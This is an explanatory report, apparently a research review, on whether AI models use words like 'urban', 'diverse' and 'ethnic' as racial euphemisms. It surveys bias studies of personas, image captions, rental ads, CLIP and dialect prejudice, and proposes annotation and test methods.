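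The models described facilities in white communities as "neat", "friendly" and "efficient", and those in Black communities as "inadequate", "limited" and "delayed". The gap was clearest for roads, water and housing. The models often mentioned the cultural or historical significance of amenities in Black communities, while in white communities they praised the physical quality of the buildings. In the persona studies, references to culture were also more typical of descriptions of non-white people.

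None of these adjectives stands in for race, which the prompt had already named. They may also describe real conditions, since many Black neighbourhoods in the United States have suffered from decades of underinvestment. But a user who asked for ten sentences about the roads in a Black community did not ask for bad roads. The paper picks out contrasting words by reading and does not score them, so it can't show whether "urban" was also more common. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each model wrote its sentences in batches of ten, and sentences in one batch probably resemble each other.

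The Maryland result limits what we can infer from the persona studies. GPT-4 did not use words such as "poor" and "ghetto" when describing Black people, but other models readily described bad housing in a Black neighbourhood. So a model could avoid insulting a character and still put that character in a run-down street.

*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, by Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, found that AI-written hospital discharge instructions hardly differed by the patient's race or ethnicity in tone, subjectivity, reading difficulty or choice of common words. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 the records of 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients. Each model received each record four times, with only the patient's race or ethnicity changed. The one significant difference, in how many people, places and other specific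 things GPT-4 named, was no longer significant when the researchers compared the groups in pairs and corrected for the number of tests.

This is reassuring about what the study measured, but Hanna and colleagues tested only the 10 and the 50 most frequent words in each model's output. "Urban" would have to be very common in medical instructions to be among them. Their test also treated the four versions of a patient's instructions as independent texts, although the versions were so alike that their word counts varied much less than those of independent texts would. Comparing each patient's four versions directly could have detected smaller differences.

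The task matters at least as much as the statistics. Discharge instructions tell a patient which pills to take and when to come back. They rarely describe the patient, so they have little use for words like "resilient", "vibrant" or "urban". All four models received the patient's race, just as the persona models did, and still produced nearly the same text for everyone. Naming a race is therefore not enough to produce marked vocabulary unless the task also calls for describing a person.

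### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent audits cover newer models, but they mostly measure things other than word choice. They suggest that racial associations persist, which is relevant because a model can stop using a particular adjective and still make the same association.

In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5-9B and Ministral-14B fill in personality questionnaires while playing companions of different races. Asian male companions scored as more submissive than white male companions in all three models. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male companions scored as more aggressive than white male companions in Qwen and Ministral, the two models with downloadable weights. A questionnaire forces the model to choose a number, so it can reveal a stereotype that a polite self-description would leave out.

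The paper also cites Liv, an AI profile that Meta introduced on Instagram and Facebook in 2023 as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Liv talked about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken and about celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa. Critics called the profile a caricature, and Meta removed its AI profiles after they attracted wide attention in 2025. The profile names Liv's race directly, without euphemism, and is closer to the persona vocabulary, where a person's culture takes up most of the portrait. Some of the 12 companion users Wang and colleagues interviewed disliked overt racial signals but still expected a character's answers to be culturally distinctive.

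Newer models also continue to use positive wording. *Marked Personas* found stereotypes in flattering language, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text that models wrote in that dialect contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing but scored as more positive than comparable human text. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compares people's life stories with AI summaries of them. The summaries made white men's stories more positive and gave them the largest relative increases in competence. Llama's summaries gave Black men's stories more "dominance", a measure of strength and control, and "strength" was already a marked word for Black personas in 2023.

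Names can lead models to similar settings without any mention of race. *Insidious by Design* (2026) describes how four models continued stories about characters with South African and other African names. Characters with Black African names usually lived in townships, the districts to which apartheid governments confined Black people, or on the edges of cities. One wanted to escape the "chaos" of Harare. Stories about characters with Afrikaans names, such as Hennie van Wyk, were different. The township has much the same role as the inner city in American texts, so an audit for "urban" alone would miss it.

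Names also affected ratings in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). Of 19 models, 18 rated texts with Black names as more aggressive on average, though the average gap was tiny (0.012) and only one model's gap was significant. All 19 reversed the usual bias in hiring. The paper suggests that developers may have trained specifically against name discrimination in hiring, which is easy to test and attracts publicity. If so, models can lose one well-known bias while keeping less visible ones. The use of "urban" in captions has had far less publicity than hiring discrimination.

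Leaving race out of a text prompt creates a different problem, because the model may then invent few or no people of some races. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million personas of American workers in 41 occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, and Black workers were almost absent from many occupations. Researchers can't compare how a model describes Black and white accountants if it never invents a Black accountant. Picture prompts avoid this problem because they show what a person looks like without naming a race.

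### Different models or different prompts?

The dates suggest that "vibrant" and "heritage" did not replace "urban" and "ethnic". GPT-3.5 was already using the first pair as marked vocabulary in December 2022, and the four models in the parallel-image experiment all date from 2023, so the first pair appeared no later than the second. The two pairs also mark different groups, since neither "vibrant" nor "heritage" is especially typical of Black personas in the 2025 study.

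The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | How the model learned the race | Task | The three words and Black subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and Kiritchenko | picture | descriptions, stories, keywords | "diverse" for three models, "urban" and "ethnic" for one each |
| Cheng and colleagues | named in prompt | self-descriptions | none |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | named in prompt | answers to personal questions | none in the short lists |
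| Huang and colleagues | picture | descriptions | none in the short lists |

The prompt can explain much of this. When a user asks for a Black woman, her race is already stated, so the model can go straight to what it associates with Black women, such as strength, jazz or Atlanta. When the model has only a picture, it may leave race out, or "urban" or "diverse" can convey it indirectly. Descriptions of white people support this explanation, because models wrote "white" when the prompt included the word and left it out when they had only a picture.

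The results from the photographs are harder to explain this way, because Huang and colleagues did not name a race either, yet none of the three words appeared in their lists. Newer models may use the words less, but Huang and colleagues asked only for descriptions, whereas Fraser and Kiritchenko also asked for stories and keywords. The photographs also showed people at work in kitchens, courtrooms and fire stations, which give a model less reason to mention a city than a picture of a person in a ski mask does.

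A direct test would give current models the PAIRS pictures and the original six prompts, then repeat the prompts with everyone's race named, including white people's. If "urban" appeared only when race was not named, the prompt would be the better explanation. If it appeared in neither version, but the 2023 models still produced it in the same test, the models would have changed. Better pictures are also now available. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited only the faces in real photographs, producing 480 images across six occupations and ten demographic groups. They used the images for forced choices, guesses about social status and salary recommendations. If models were asked for stories about these images, clothes and background could not explain any difference between groups in the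 use of "urban".

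## When is such a word a euphemism, and when is it a fair description?

A high association score can't show whether a word stood in for race, so someone has to read the sentences. If 29 of the 30 uses of "urban" for Black subjects in the earlier invented example describe streets, the model tends to place Black people in cities. That tendency may be worth reporting, but "urban" is not a euphemism in those 29 sentences.

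Five checks help to tell the cases apart:

1. What does the word describe?
2. Does the text also name race?
3. Does the word disappear when only the person's apparent race changes?
4. Would a more specific word say the same thing?
5. Do independent readers agree on the meaning?

### What the word describes

"Urban" can literally describe a street, and it can name a style of clothes or music. It fits a person less easily, because few captions need to say that someone lives in a city. "A diverse class" and "people of every ethnic background" can also be literal, but "a diverse man" and "an ethnic man" can't.

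A parser (a program that analyses grammar) can list the noun that each "urban" modifies. This sorts many cases quickly, but grammar alone can mislead. "Urban teenagers" describes people, yet in a paragraph that compares them with rural teenagers, "urban" means only that they live in cities. Without such a contrast, the word is more likely to refer to race.

### Whether the text also names race

A euphemism takes the place of a racial label, so whether a word is a euphemism depends partly on whether the text also uses the label. Pfeiffer and Hu counted an expression as indirect only if the same sentence did not name the group. For model-generated text, a single sentence is too little to judge by. A story might introduce "an African American runner" in its opening line and mention "his urban roots" in its last. Readers already know his race by then, so "urban" doesn't hide it.

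The word can still be harmful when the text names race. In "a Black man with an urban attitude", "urban" probably adds a stereotype about Black men, even though it doesn't replace "Black". It is useful to record whether a racial term occurs in the same sentence, elsewhere in the text or nowhere, and to reserve "euphemism" mainly for texts with no racial term.

### Changing only the person

Suppose a model captions two parallel images of the bus stop 50 times each. It calls the Black woman "urban" in nine captions and never uses the word for the white woman. Both stand on the same city street, so the street can't explain the difference. If the counts were nine and eight, "urban" would look like a clumsy way to say that the picture shows a city.

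One can also keep the person and change the scene. If the model still writes "an urban woman" when the Black woman is leaning on a farm gate, nothing in the picture fits the literal sense of "urban". Comparing pictures of two people can miss city details in the background of one of them, and changing the scene guards against that.

These swaps show that apparent race affected the choice of word, but not that the word refers to race.

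### Putting a plainer word in its place

One can test what the word refers to by replacing it with the most direct wording that keeps the point of the sentence. "A busy urban street" can become "a busy city street" without losing anything. If only "Black" or "not white" would explain why the word is there, it is standing in for race.

In *FEED PETs*, Lee, Shode and colleagues (2023) measured how vague euphemisms are by asking six annotators to reword phrases in context and comparing their answers. The answers for "passed away" were all "died" or "dead", while those for "freedom fighters" ranged from "reformers" to "terrorists". The same test would be informative for "urban". If six readers all reworded it as "Black", they would be reading it as a racial term. Answers split between "Black", "poor" and "from the city" would show that the word is too vague to be useful in a caption.

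The Diversity Style Guide's *coded language* entry lists "inner-city" and "urban" among terms that can refer to people with low incomes as well as to Black people or people of color in general. Anyone paraphrasing these terms therefore has to distinguish race from poverty, because the terms themselves may not.

### Easy and hard sentences

The table applies these checks to nine invented sentences, each written about a picture of a Black person.

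| Sentence | The word describes | More specific wording | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She waits on an urban street." | a place | "a city street" | literal |
| "An urban woman waits for the bus." | a person | "a Black woman" | stands in for race |
| "He has an urban style." | clothes | "He wears a hoodie and white trainers." | unclear |
| "She teaches a diverse class." | a group | "a class with pupils from nine countries" | literal, if true |
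| "A diverse man smiles at the camera." | a person | "a Black man" | stands in for race |
| "He lives in a diverse neighbourhood." | the residents | "a neighbourhood of Somali and Polish families" | unclear |
| "The clinic treats people of all ethnic backgrounds." | everyone | none needed | literal |
| "An ethnic woman arranges flowers." | a person | "a Black woman" | stands in for race |
| "She wears ethnic jewellery." | an object | "a necklace of red coral beads" | unclear |

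"Urban style" is hard to classify because it is an established name for a kind of fashion. If a model uses it for both a Black man and a white man in the same hoodie, the phrase describes the hoodie. If the model calls the white man's outfit "casual" instead, "urban" still describes the clothes, but the choice of word depends on who is wearing them. Even then it isn't quite a euphemism, since "a Black style" would be an odd thing to write, but it can work as a code word because readers may infer the man's race from it.

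A writer with census figures can accurately call a neighbourhood "diverse". A model given only an image of one man on a porch has no information about his neighbours, so the description is a guess. If the guess changes with the man's skin colour, it is based on his race. "Diverse" might then mean that the area is mixed or that it is mostly Black, and a model asked who lives there would have to invent the answer.

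"Ethnic jewellery" is a problem for a different reason. The adjective leaves out the necklace's material and its place of origin, if it has one, and shows only that the writer finds the necklace foreign. Even if the model used the phrase equally for women of every race, its wording would still treat one culture's jewellery as ordinary and another's as ethnic.

### When the prompt asks about groups

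A prompt can also lead a model to use these words. Fraser and Kiritchenko's sixth free-text prompt, which mentions "different groups", may have done so. A cautious model might answer that Americans are a diverse people and that nobody should stereotype an ethnic group. This answer uses "diverse" and "ethnic" without describing anyone in the picture.

InstructBLIP's list for the white man in the orange jumpsuit, which includes "ethnic", seems to come from such disclaimers. Its words "different", "group" and "perceive" echo the prompt, and the word pairs "term race" and "ethnicity gender" probably come from a phrase such as "in terms of race, ethnicity, gender".

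One prompt in six is enough to affect a pooled result. Each model answered this prompt 60 times about Black subjects and 60 times about white subjects. Suppose "diverse" appeared 15 times in the answers about Black subjects and 5 times in those about white subjects, and 10 times for each group under the other five prompts combined. The totals would be 25 and 15. With equal amounts of text for each group, the association score would be 0.74, above the cut-off of 0.6, even though the ordinary descriptions and stories showed no difference.

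The prompt was the same for every picture, so it can't by itself explain why a word is more common for Black subjects. Perhaps the model treats a Black person as a representative of a group and a white person as an individual. That would be a bias, but a different one from using "diverse" to mean "Black". Scoring each prompt separately would show which prompts produce the difference, and rerunning the prompt without the words "different groups" would show how much of the difference depends on that phrase.

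### How well do people agree?

The 1,965 passages in the euphemism-detection competition come from a corpus described in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (Gavidia, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched American web pages for 184 potentially euphemistic terms and labelled each use by hand. Of the 129 terms in the final corpus, 58 have both euphemistic and literal examples and 71 have only euphemistic ones.

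Five annotators labelled 500 of the sentences, and pairs of them agreed 72 percent of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.415, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a word was a euphemism because they understood the sentence differently. In other cases they agreed on the meaning but still chose different labels. They all read "overweight" as "fat", for example, but disagreed about whether it was a euphemism. They also disagreed about terms that have become standard in some field, such as "venereal disease" in medicine. The same could happen with "a diverse candidate", which a recruiter may regard as the normal professional term. For words like "urban" and "diverse", it is therefore better to ask annotators what the word means in a sentence than whether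 it is a euphemism.

### What programs can do

Reading every sentence is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Lee, Shode and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on a slightly corrected version of the same corpus to flag euphemistic uses. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged uses that are euphemistic) with recall (the share of euphemistic uses that are flagged), was 0.85 for vague terms and 0.79 for more definite ones.

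The literal uses that the program often mislabelled tended to have many words about death, politics and other sensitive topics around them, while the euphemisms it often missed had unusually few. The researchers could not establish that these words caused the errors. If they did, such a program might flag a literal "urban street" in a story about a robbery and miss the euphemistic "an urban woman" in a cheerful caption.

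*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) presents a glossary of 340 dog whistles and classes "inner city" as an indirect, stereotype-based description of a group. The researchers also asked GPT-3 what the expressions meant. It gave the covert meaning in 8.5 percent of its answers when the prompt offered no help, and in 54.3 percent when the prompt defined a dog whistle and asked what the term "secretly" meant. A commercial toxicity filter rated hateful sentences as far less toxic once a dog whistle replaced the group's name. Such a filter would be unlikely to flag "an urban woman".

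*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) used the glossary to separate coded uses from innocent ones. Given a definition of a dog whistle and a few examples, the best model, Gemini, could tell whether a new sentence contained one 87 percent of the time but explained it correctly only 74 percent of the time. Crowdworkers scored 67 and 47 percent on the two tasks. They were mostly white, and only two were Black, so their scores may be a poor guide to how Black readers would do.

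The models did better with an easier task. The researchers gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences, and asked which sentences used the term that way. They repeated the question several times and kept only the labels that never changed. Precision reached 96.2 percent in tests, but the method missed more coded uses. They then applied it to 100,000 excerpts from Reddit and congressional speeches, which produced the Silent Signals dataset of 16,550 coded examples. When they checked 400 of these by hand, 85.3 percent were correct, or 89.4 percent if they included coded meanings that the glossary did not list.

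Most of the remaining errors were passages that discussed or criticised the coded meaning. A sentence such as "People say 'urban' when they mean Black" would be a similar case, and a model's disclaimers about stereotypes could easily lead to more such errors.

Precision would probably fall further for a word that is usually used literally. Suppose a program finds 80 percent of racial uses and wrongly flags 10 percent of literal ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, 89 percent of its flags would be correct. But if only 20 of 200 uses of "urban" were racial, it would flag 16 of those and 18 of the other 180, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct. Kruk and colleagues had a similar problem with "single" and "based", which are so often used literally that they left both out of the congressional data and sampled fewer examples of them from Reddit.

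Newer work covers more kinds of code:

- *IYKYK* (2025) tests whether language models can identify and decode the private vocabulary of extremist groups. Experts there judge whether a word belongs to a group's vocabulary, given examples of its use. A single verdict on "urban" would not help, since its meaning changes from sentence to sentence.
- *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) asks models to spot coded language in Chinese online reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash the best recall and Qwen2.5-7B the best precision, so the choice of model depends on which error matters more.
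- *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the mechanisms behind indirect language, for use in detection by language models.

None of the accuracy figures above is for "urban", "diverse" or "ethnic". The 129 terms in Gavidia's corpus include "inner city", "people of color" and "low-income", but none of the three adjectives on its own. All 20 of its examples of "inner city" are euphemistic, so a program trained on them has no literal examples to learn from. Kruk and colleagues do not list their 298 terms in the paper. Pfeiffer and Hu's catalogue includes "urban" and "diversity", but it has no examples of their innocent uses, which a test would need.

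Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2024 and would probably do better. Researchers should still test them on a few hundred hand-labelled sentences containing the three words before relying on their labels. It would also be sensible to label with a different model from the one under study, because a model that writes "an urban woman" as a normal caption may also label it as one.

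### A small annotation scheme

For a few hundred uses, people can do the whole job. Each use of the word gets one row with these fields:

| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| What the word describes | place; object or style; one person; group; general remark; unclear |
| Explicit racial term | same sentence; elsewhere in the text; nowhere |
| Paraphrase | the most direct wording that keeps the meaning |
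| Meaning | literal; race; poverty; more than one; unclear |
| Confidence | 1 (not sure) to 3 (very sure) |

A program can fill in the field for racial terms. At least two people should fill in the other fields independently, without knowing which group the text describes. Otherwise they may read "urban" as code for race only because they know the subject is Black. The researcher can hide names and racial labels for the first reading. Annotators can then see the full text and the picture, and revise their answers in a separate column. Black and white readers may differ, as they did in White's experiments, so the annotators should include several of each, and the two groups' answers are worth reporting separately.

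Agreement on the meaning can then be measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators label 100 uses of "urban" as literal or racial. They agree that 80 are literal and 8 are racial, and they disagree about the other 12, so their raw agreement is 88 percent. Krippendorff's alpha corrects this for chance. Of their 200 labels, 172 are "literal" and 28 are "racial", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 24.2 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.12 ÷ 0.242), or about 0.50. A common rule of thumb is to require 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The annotators agree on only 8 of the 20 uses that at least one of them labeled racial, so they should discuss those uses, clarify the instructions and label a new sample.

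### What to report

Imagine that annotators have now read the 42 uses of "urban" in the running example:

| "Urban" describes | Black subjects | White subjects |
|---|---|---|
| a place | 19 | 10 |
| clothes or style | 4 | 1 |
| the person, meaning race | 7 | 1 |

The original comparison of 30 with 12 was statistically significant. The comparison relevant to euphemism is seven with one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time, even if the uses were independent. A careful researcher would say that the model used "urban" more for Black subjects, mostly to describe their surroundings, and that a few uses seemed to stand in for race. A stronger conclusion would require more scenes.

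The report should name the model and version, reproduce the prompts, and give the scores along with the counts for each prompt and group. It should say how many of the seven texts contained no explicit racial term, give the alpha and describe the annotators. It should also print all eight sentences in which "urban" described a person, so that readers can disagree. To find out whether anyone finds those sentences offensive, the researcher would have to ask readers separately.

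## Where do the models get this vocabulary?

The models most likely learn this vocabulary from human writing, in which people use different words for white and Black people and for the places where they live. The evidence for this is good for racial labels such as "African American", but thinner for "urban", "diverse" and "ethnic". Other causes may contribute. The component that processes images may treat whiteness as the default, training may discourage explicit racial terms and leave the indirect ones, and developers sometimes add such words to users' prompts.

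### How people caption pictures

Developers often train captioning models on photographs that paid workers have described. Flickr30K, a widely used collection, has more than 30,000 photographs with five descriptions each. Its creators assumed that the workers reported only what they could see. Van Miltenburg (2016) disputed this in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*. He sorted the 697 images whose descriptions mention a baby and looked for phrases such as "black baby".

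| Apparent race | Images | Images where a description named race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 (1%) |
| Asian | 66 | 3 (5%) |
| Black | 36 | 4 (11%) |

A couple more images would change the last two percentages a lot, and the Asian count includes descriptions that mention the mother's race instead of the baby's. Van Miltenburg also noticed that workers called many dark-skinned people "African-American" regardless of where the photograph was taken. The models in the parallel-image experiment used the same term for computer-generated people, who had no nationality. Julia Hockenmaier, who led the work on Flickr30K, told Motherboard that she would not be surprised if some captions conveyed stereotypes, although her team had wanted factual descriptions.

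The pattern also appears in COCO, a larger collection. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, estimated that its annotators named race for 0.03 percent of people who appear white and 0.54 percent of those who appear Black. In about a quarter of the cases where an annotator called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race.

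The ratio is 18 to 1, but even the higher rate, 0.54 percent, is very low. A model that copied these annotators exactly would almost never write "African American", but the models in the parallel-image experiment used the term often. Part of the difference may be that stories and detailed descriptions have more room to mention race than one-sentence captions do. Captions can therefore explain why models name race mainly for Black people, but not why they name it so often.

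Zhao and colleagues also tested six captioning systems they had trained on COCO. Five never used a racial term. The sixth, Transformer, used racial or cultural terms in captions for 14 images, and for 10 of those images no human caption contained one. For example, its caption for a street scene included the word "indians", where the human caption used only "people".

Another of their tests is closer to the question about "urban". They checked whether the 100 most common caption words, excluding racial terms, could predict skin tone in 876 photographs matched by scene. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, human captions scored 61.8 and the six systems' captions scored between 62.8 and 68.0. In the captions of one system, AoANet, "road" was more strongly associated with darker skin than "street" was, though the images looked similar. This shows that a captioning model can vary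 its use of an ordinary word with skin tone, even when the word isn't a euphemism. The margins of error are too wide to say that most of the systems exaggerated the human pattern.

The photographs in COCO also differ by skin tone, with darker-skinned people appearing more often with vehicles and outdoor objects, and lighter-skinned people with furniture and other indoor objects. A model could learn to associate dark skin with streets from this pattern alone, even if every annotator chose words impartially.

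People sometimes mention that a person is white. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) showed workers 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background and asked for ten short labels per portrait. The table gives the share of American workers' responses with at least one label for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

| Person in the portrait | Women | Men |
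|---|---|---|
| Asian | 62% | 58% |
| Black | 40% | 42% |
| Latino | 39% | 31% |
| White | 28% | 39% |

The American workers mentioned race barely more often for Black men than for white men. When answers from workers in India were included, the difference between Black and white men was statistically significant, but the difference between Black and white women was not. A plain portrait offers little else to describe, so having to give ten labels may lead people to state what they would normally leave out. The models in the parallel-image experiment mentioned race less evenly than these workers did, since none of their lists for white subjects included "white" or "Caucasian".

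All three studies are about racial labels. They support the claim that models learn from people's choices about whose race to mention, but they don't show that annotators write "urban" in place of "Black".

### "Diverse" in rental advertisements

Housing advertisements are a better source of indirect words, because American law has long kept explicit mentions of race out of them. For *Seattle Rental Ad Texts and Processes of Segregation*, Kennedy (2019) collected Craigslist advertisements and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 45,000. He then looked for the words that best predicted whether an advertisement came from an area with an above-median share of Black residents.

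"Diverse" was one of them, along with "light rail", "airport", "community college" and "gated". The words for areas with an above-median share of white residents included "charming", "classic" and "restaurants". "Urban" was on neither list.

This is the most direct evidence that people use one of the three words more often in connection with Black people. However, "diverse" may have been an accurate description. Only 14 of the 848 census tracts were in the "majority non-White" category, so many areas with relatively large Black populations were probably racially mixed. Kennedy also warns that his word lists do not account for differences in income.

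His other comparisons address some of these problems. Seattle's light rail runs through areas where more Black people live, so he looked only at homes within a mile of the line. There, 21.5 percent of advertisements from areas with more Black residents mentioned light rail, compared with 13.0 percent of the others. After accounting for income, poverty and the age of the housing, he also found that advertisers in some kinds of less white neighbourhoods mentioned security more often, even though tax records showed fewer buildings with security systems there.

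*The Unequal Availability of Rental Housing* similarly reports that, even outside poor areas, advertisements in Black and Latino neighbourhoods focus more on what disqualifies a tenant than advertisements in otherwise similar white neighbourhoods do.

Kennedy does not assume that landlords intend any of this. A language model trained on such text could reproduce the pattern just by learning which words tend to occur together, whatever the landlords intended.

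### What the image encoder contributes

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their captions from the English-language internet. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and the other half does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when an image and a caption belong together, and dissimilar when they don't. CLIP can then rank possible labels for a new image.

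Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, used this ranking to find out which people CLIP marks. For 86,744 photographs of faces from seven racial or ethnic groups, they compared the label "a photo of a person" with labels that named a race or ethnicity. To keep large groups from dominating, they repeatedly drew random samples of equal size and averaged the results.

The neutral label came first for 47.9 percent of white people. It came first at most 5.0 percent of the time for Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the test on three sets of images, and CLIP chose the neutral label for 51, 54 and 33 percent of white faces. The default therefore depends on the images, since CLIP chose "white" about two-thirds of the time in the last set.

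LLaVA, one of the four models in the parallel-image experiment, shows how a vision-language model might inherit such habits. It combines CLIP's image encoder with Vicuna, a language model built for conversation. In the second stage of training, its developers used questions and answers GPT-4 had written about images without seeing them, based on COCO's captions and the positions of objects.

The encoder could contribute information about a person's appearance, and Vicuna could contribute the words and their associations, such as any link between Black people and cities. LLaVA could learn what a description should include from the questions and answers it was trained on. These are unlikely to have led LLaVA to write "Black" as often as it did, because COCO's captions so rarely mention race.

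The CLIP result is weaker evidence about LLaVA than it appears, because CLIP's preference for "person" comes from comparing its image half with its text half, and LLaVA uses only the image half. LLaVA inherits the information that distinguishes a Black face from a white one, but it has to learn elsewhere to give only one of them a racial label. The preference is better evidence about captions on the web.

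Fraser and Kiritchenko leave open where the bias enters, because their four models differ in components and training data. Researchers could find out by changing one component at a time. If "urban" became rarer when they replaced Vicuna but kept CLIP and the rest of the training the same, the language model would be the likely source.

Researchers could also examine the training data directly. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent race and gender of about 200 million people in a public collection of web images. The software labeled roughly four times as many people white as Black, the next largest group, but could not assign a race to more than half of the people it detected. Among images whose captions contained words about crime, the share of Black people was 51 percent higher than in the whole collection,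 and the share of white people was 22 percent lower.

Girrbach and colleagues also found that how often words and people occurred together in the data accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in models trained on it. That figure can't be applied to race, but researchers could use the same labels to count how often "urban" accompanies pictures of Black and white people. This would test the most likely explanation much more directly than the studies of annotators do.

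### Does training replace racial terms with indirect ones?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers, so that it produces more of the kind people prefer. According to the suppression hypothesis, if raters dislike unprompted mentions of race, the model may learn not to write "Black" but keep all its associations with Black people. It could then write "urban" instead.

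The best-known evidence for something like it concerns dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models on short texts in African American English or standardized American English. In one setting, each text was paired with a text of the same meaning in the other dialect. The researchers measured which adjectives each model associated with the speaker when the prompt didn't mention race and, separately, which adjectives it associated with African Americans when the prompt named the group. The table shows the top five adjectives for four of the models.

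| Model | African Americans, named openly | Speakers of African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
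| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback, used only favourable adjectives for the named group but only unfavourable ones for the dialect. The models also assigned speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in invented murder trials. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback hides models' racism without removing it.

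The table gives some reason for caution about the role of feedback. T5 was not trained on feedback, yet its adjectives for African Americans were much more favourable than those for the dialect. A gap can therefore exist without feedback, though feedback may have widened it. GPT-2 and GPT-4 also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback.

The experiment measured how models judge a speaker, not which words they choose when they describe someone. A model could have all those associations and never write "an urban woman". Neither this experiment nor the studies of captions and personas shows that discouraging explicit racial terms makes a model use more euphemisms.

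Some of the evidence goes against this hypothesis, since the models in the parallel-image experiment wrote "African American" freely. GPT-4o's short word list for photographs of Black people had no racial term, which fits the hypothesis, but it did not include "urban" either.

Housing advertisements written by people show a similar pattern. The University of Washington's *Terms in Seattle-area rental ads reinforce neighborhood segregation, study says* (2020) reports that openly racial language had essentially disappeared from local housing advertisements by 1970, two years after the Fair Housing Act. Half a century later, the study found that the wording still varied with an area's racial make-up. But it included no advertisements from before the law, so we can't tell whether landlords adopted indirect terms to replace the forbidden ones or had always used both.

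Researchers could test the hypothesis on models using three copies of one open model. They would train one copy to avoid explicit racial terms for people, train another to avoid equally common words unrelated to race, and leave the third unchanged. All three would then describe the same parallel images, and annotators who did not know which copy had written each text would count the uses of "urban", "diverse" and "ethnic" that stand in for race. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained to avoid racial terms will produce more of these uses than the other two, mainly for Black subjects.

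A simple increase would not be enough, because removing one word makes all the others more likely. Suppose that a model is choosing the next word in a description of a Black woman, with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Before | After blocking "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" | 30% | 0% |
| "young" | 28% | 40% |
| "urban" | 2% | 2.9% |
| all other words | 40% | 57.1% |

With the racial label blocked, "urban" and "young" both become more common by the same factor, about 1.43. If the model had given "white" a probability of only 1 percent for a white woman, blocking that word would hardly change her description. A racial gap in "urban" could therefore widen even if the model had not learned to use it as a substitute. Users would see "urban" more often either way, but to show substitution, it would have to increase by a larger factor than unrelated words such as "young".

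An easier version of the experiment would be to tell an existing model not to mention race. That would be useful to people who write prompts because it would show how the model responds to the instruction, but it wouldn't show the effects of training.

### Words that developers add

Image generators have the opposite task, turning words into pictures, but they also have a default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes earlier work by Ghosh and Caliskan, who found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

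Some developers have responded by changing how their systems handle prompts. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would show a wider range of people when a prompt did not specify race or gender. Users then asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, and some of the signs read "black" or "female". The system had apparently added those words to the prompt and drawn them on the signs.

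In late 2023, users of generators based on DALL-E 3 posted pictures containing the words "ethnically ambiguous", often misspelled. One showed Homer Simpson wearing the phrase on a name tag. Around the same time, users posted what they said were ChatGPT's instructions for writing DALL-E 3 prompts. According to these, ChatGPT was to state each person's descent and gender directly, and to use "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. If the text was genuine, OpenAI had restricted the word to roughly its literal meaning.

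Google had a more public failure in February 2024, when Gemini drew people of several races as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where a range was clearly wrong. It began to restore the feature that August, with a new image model.

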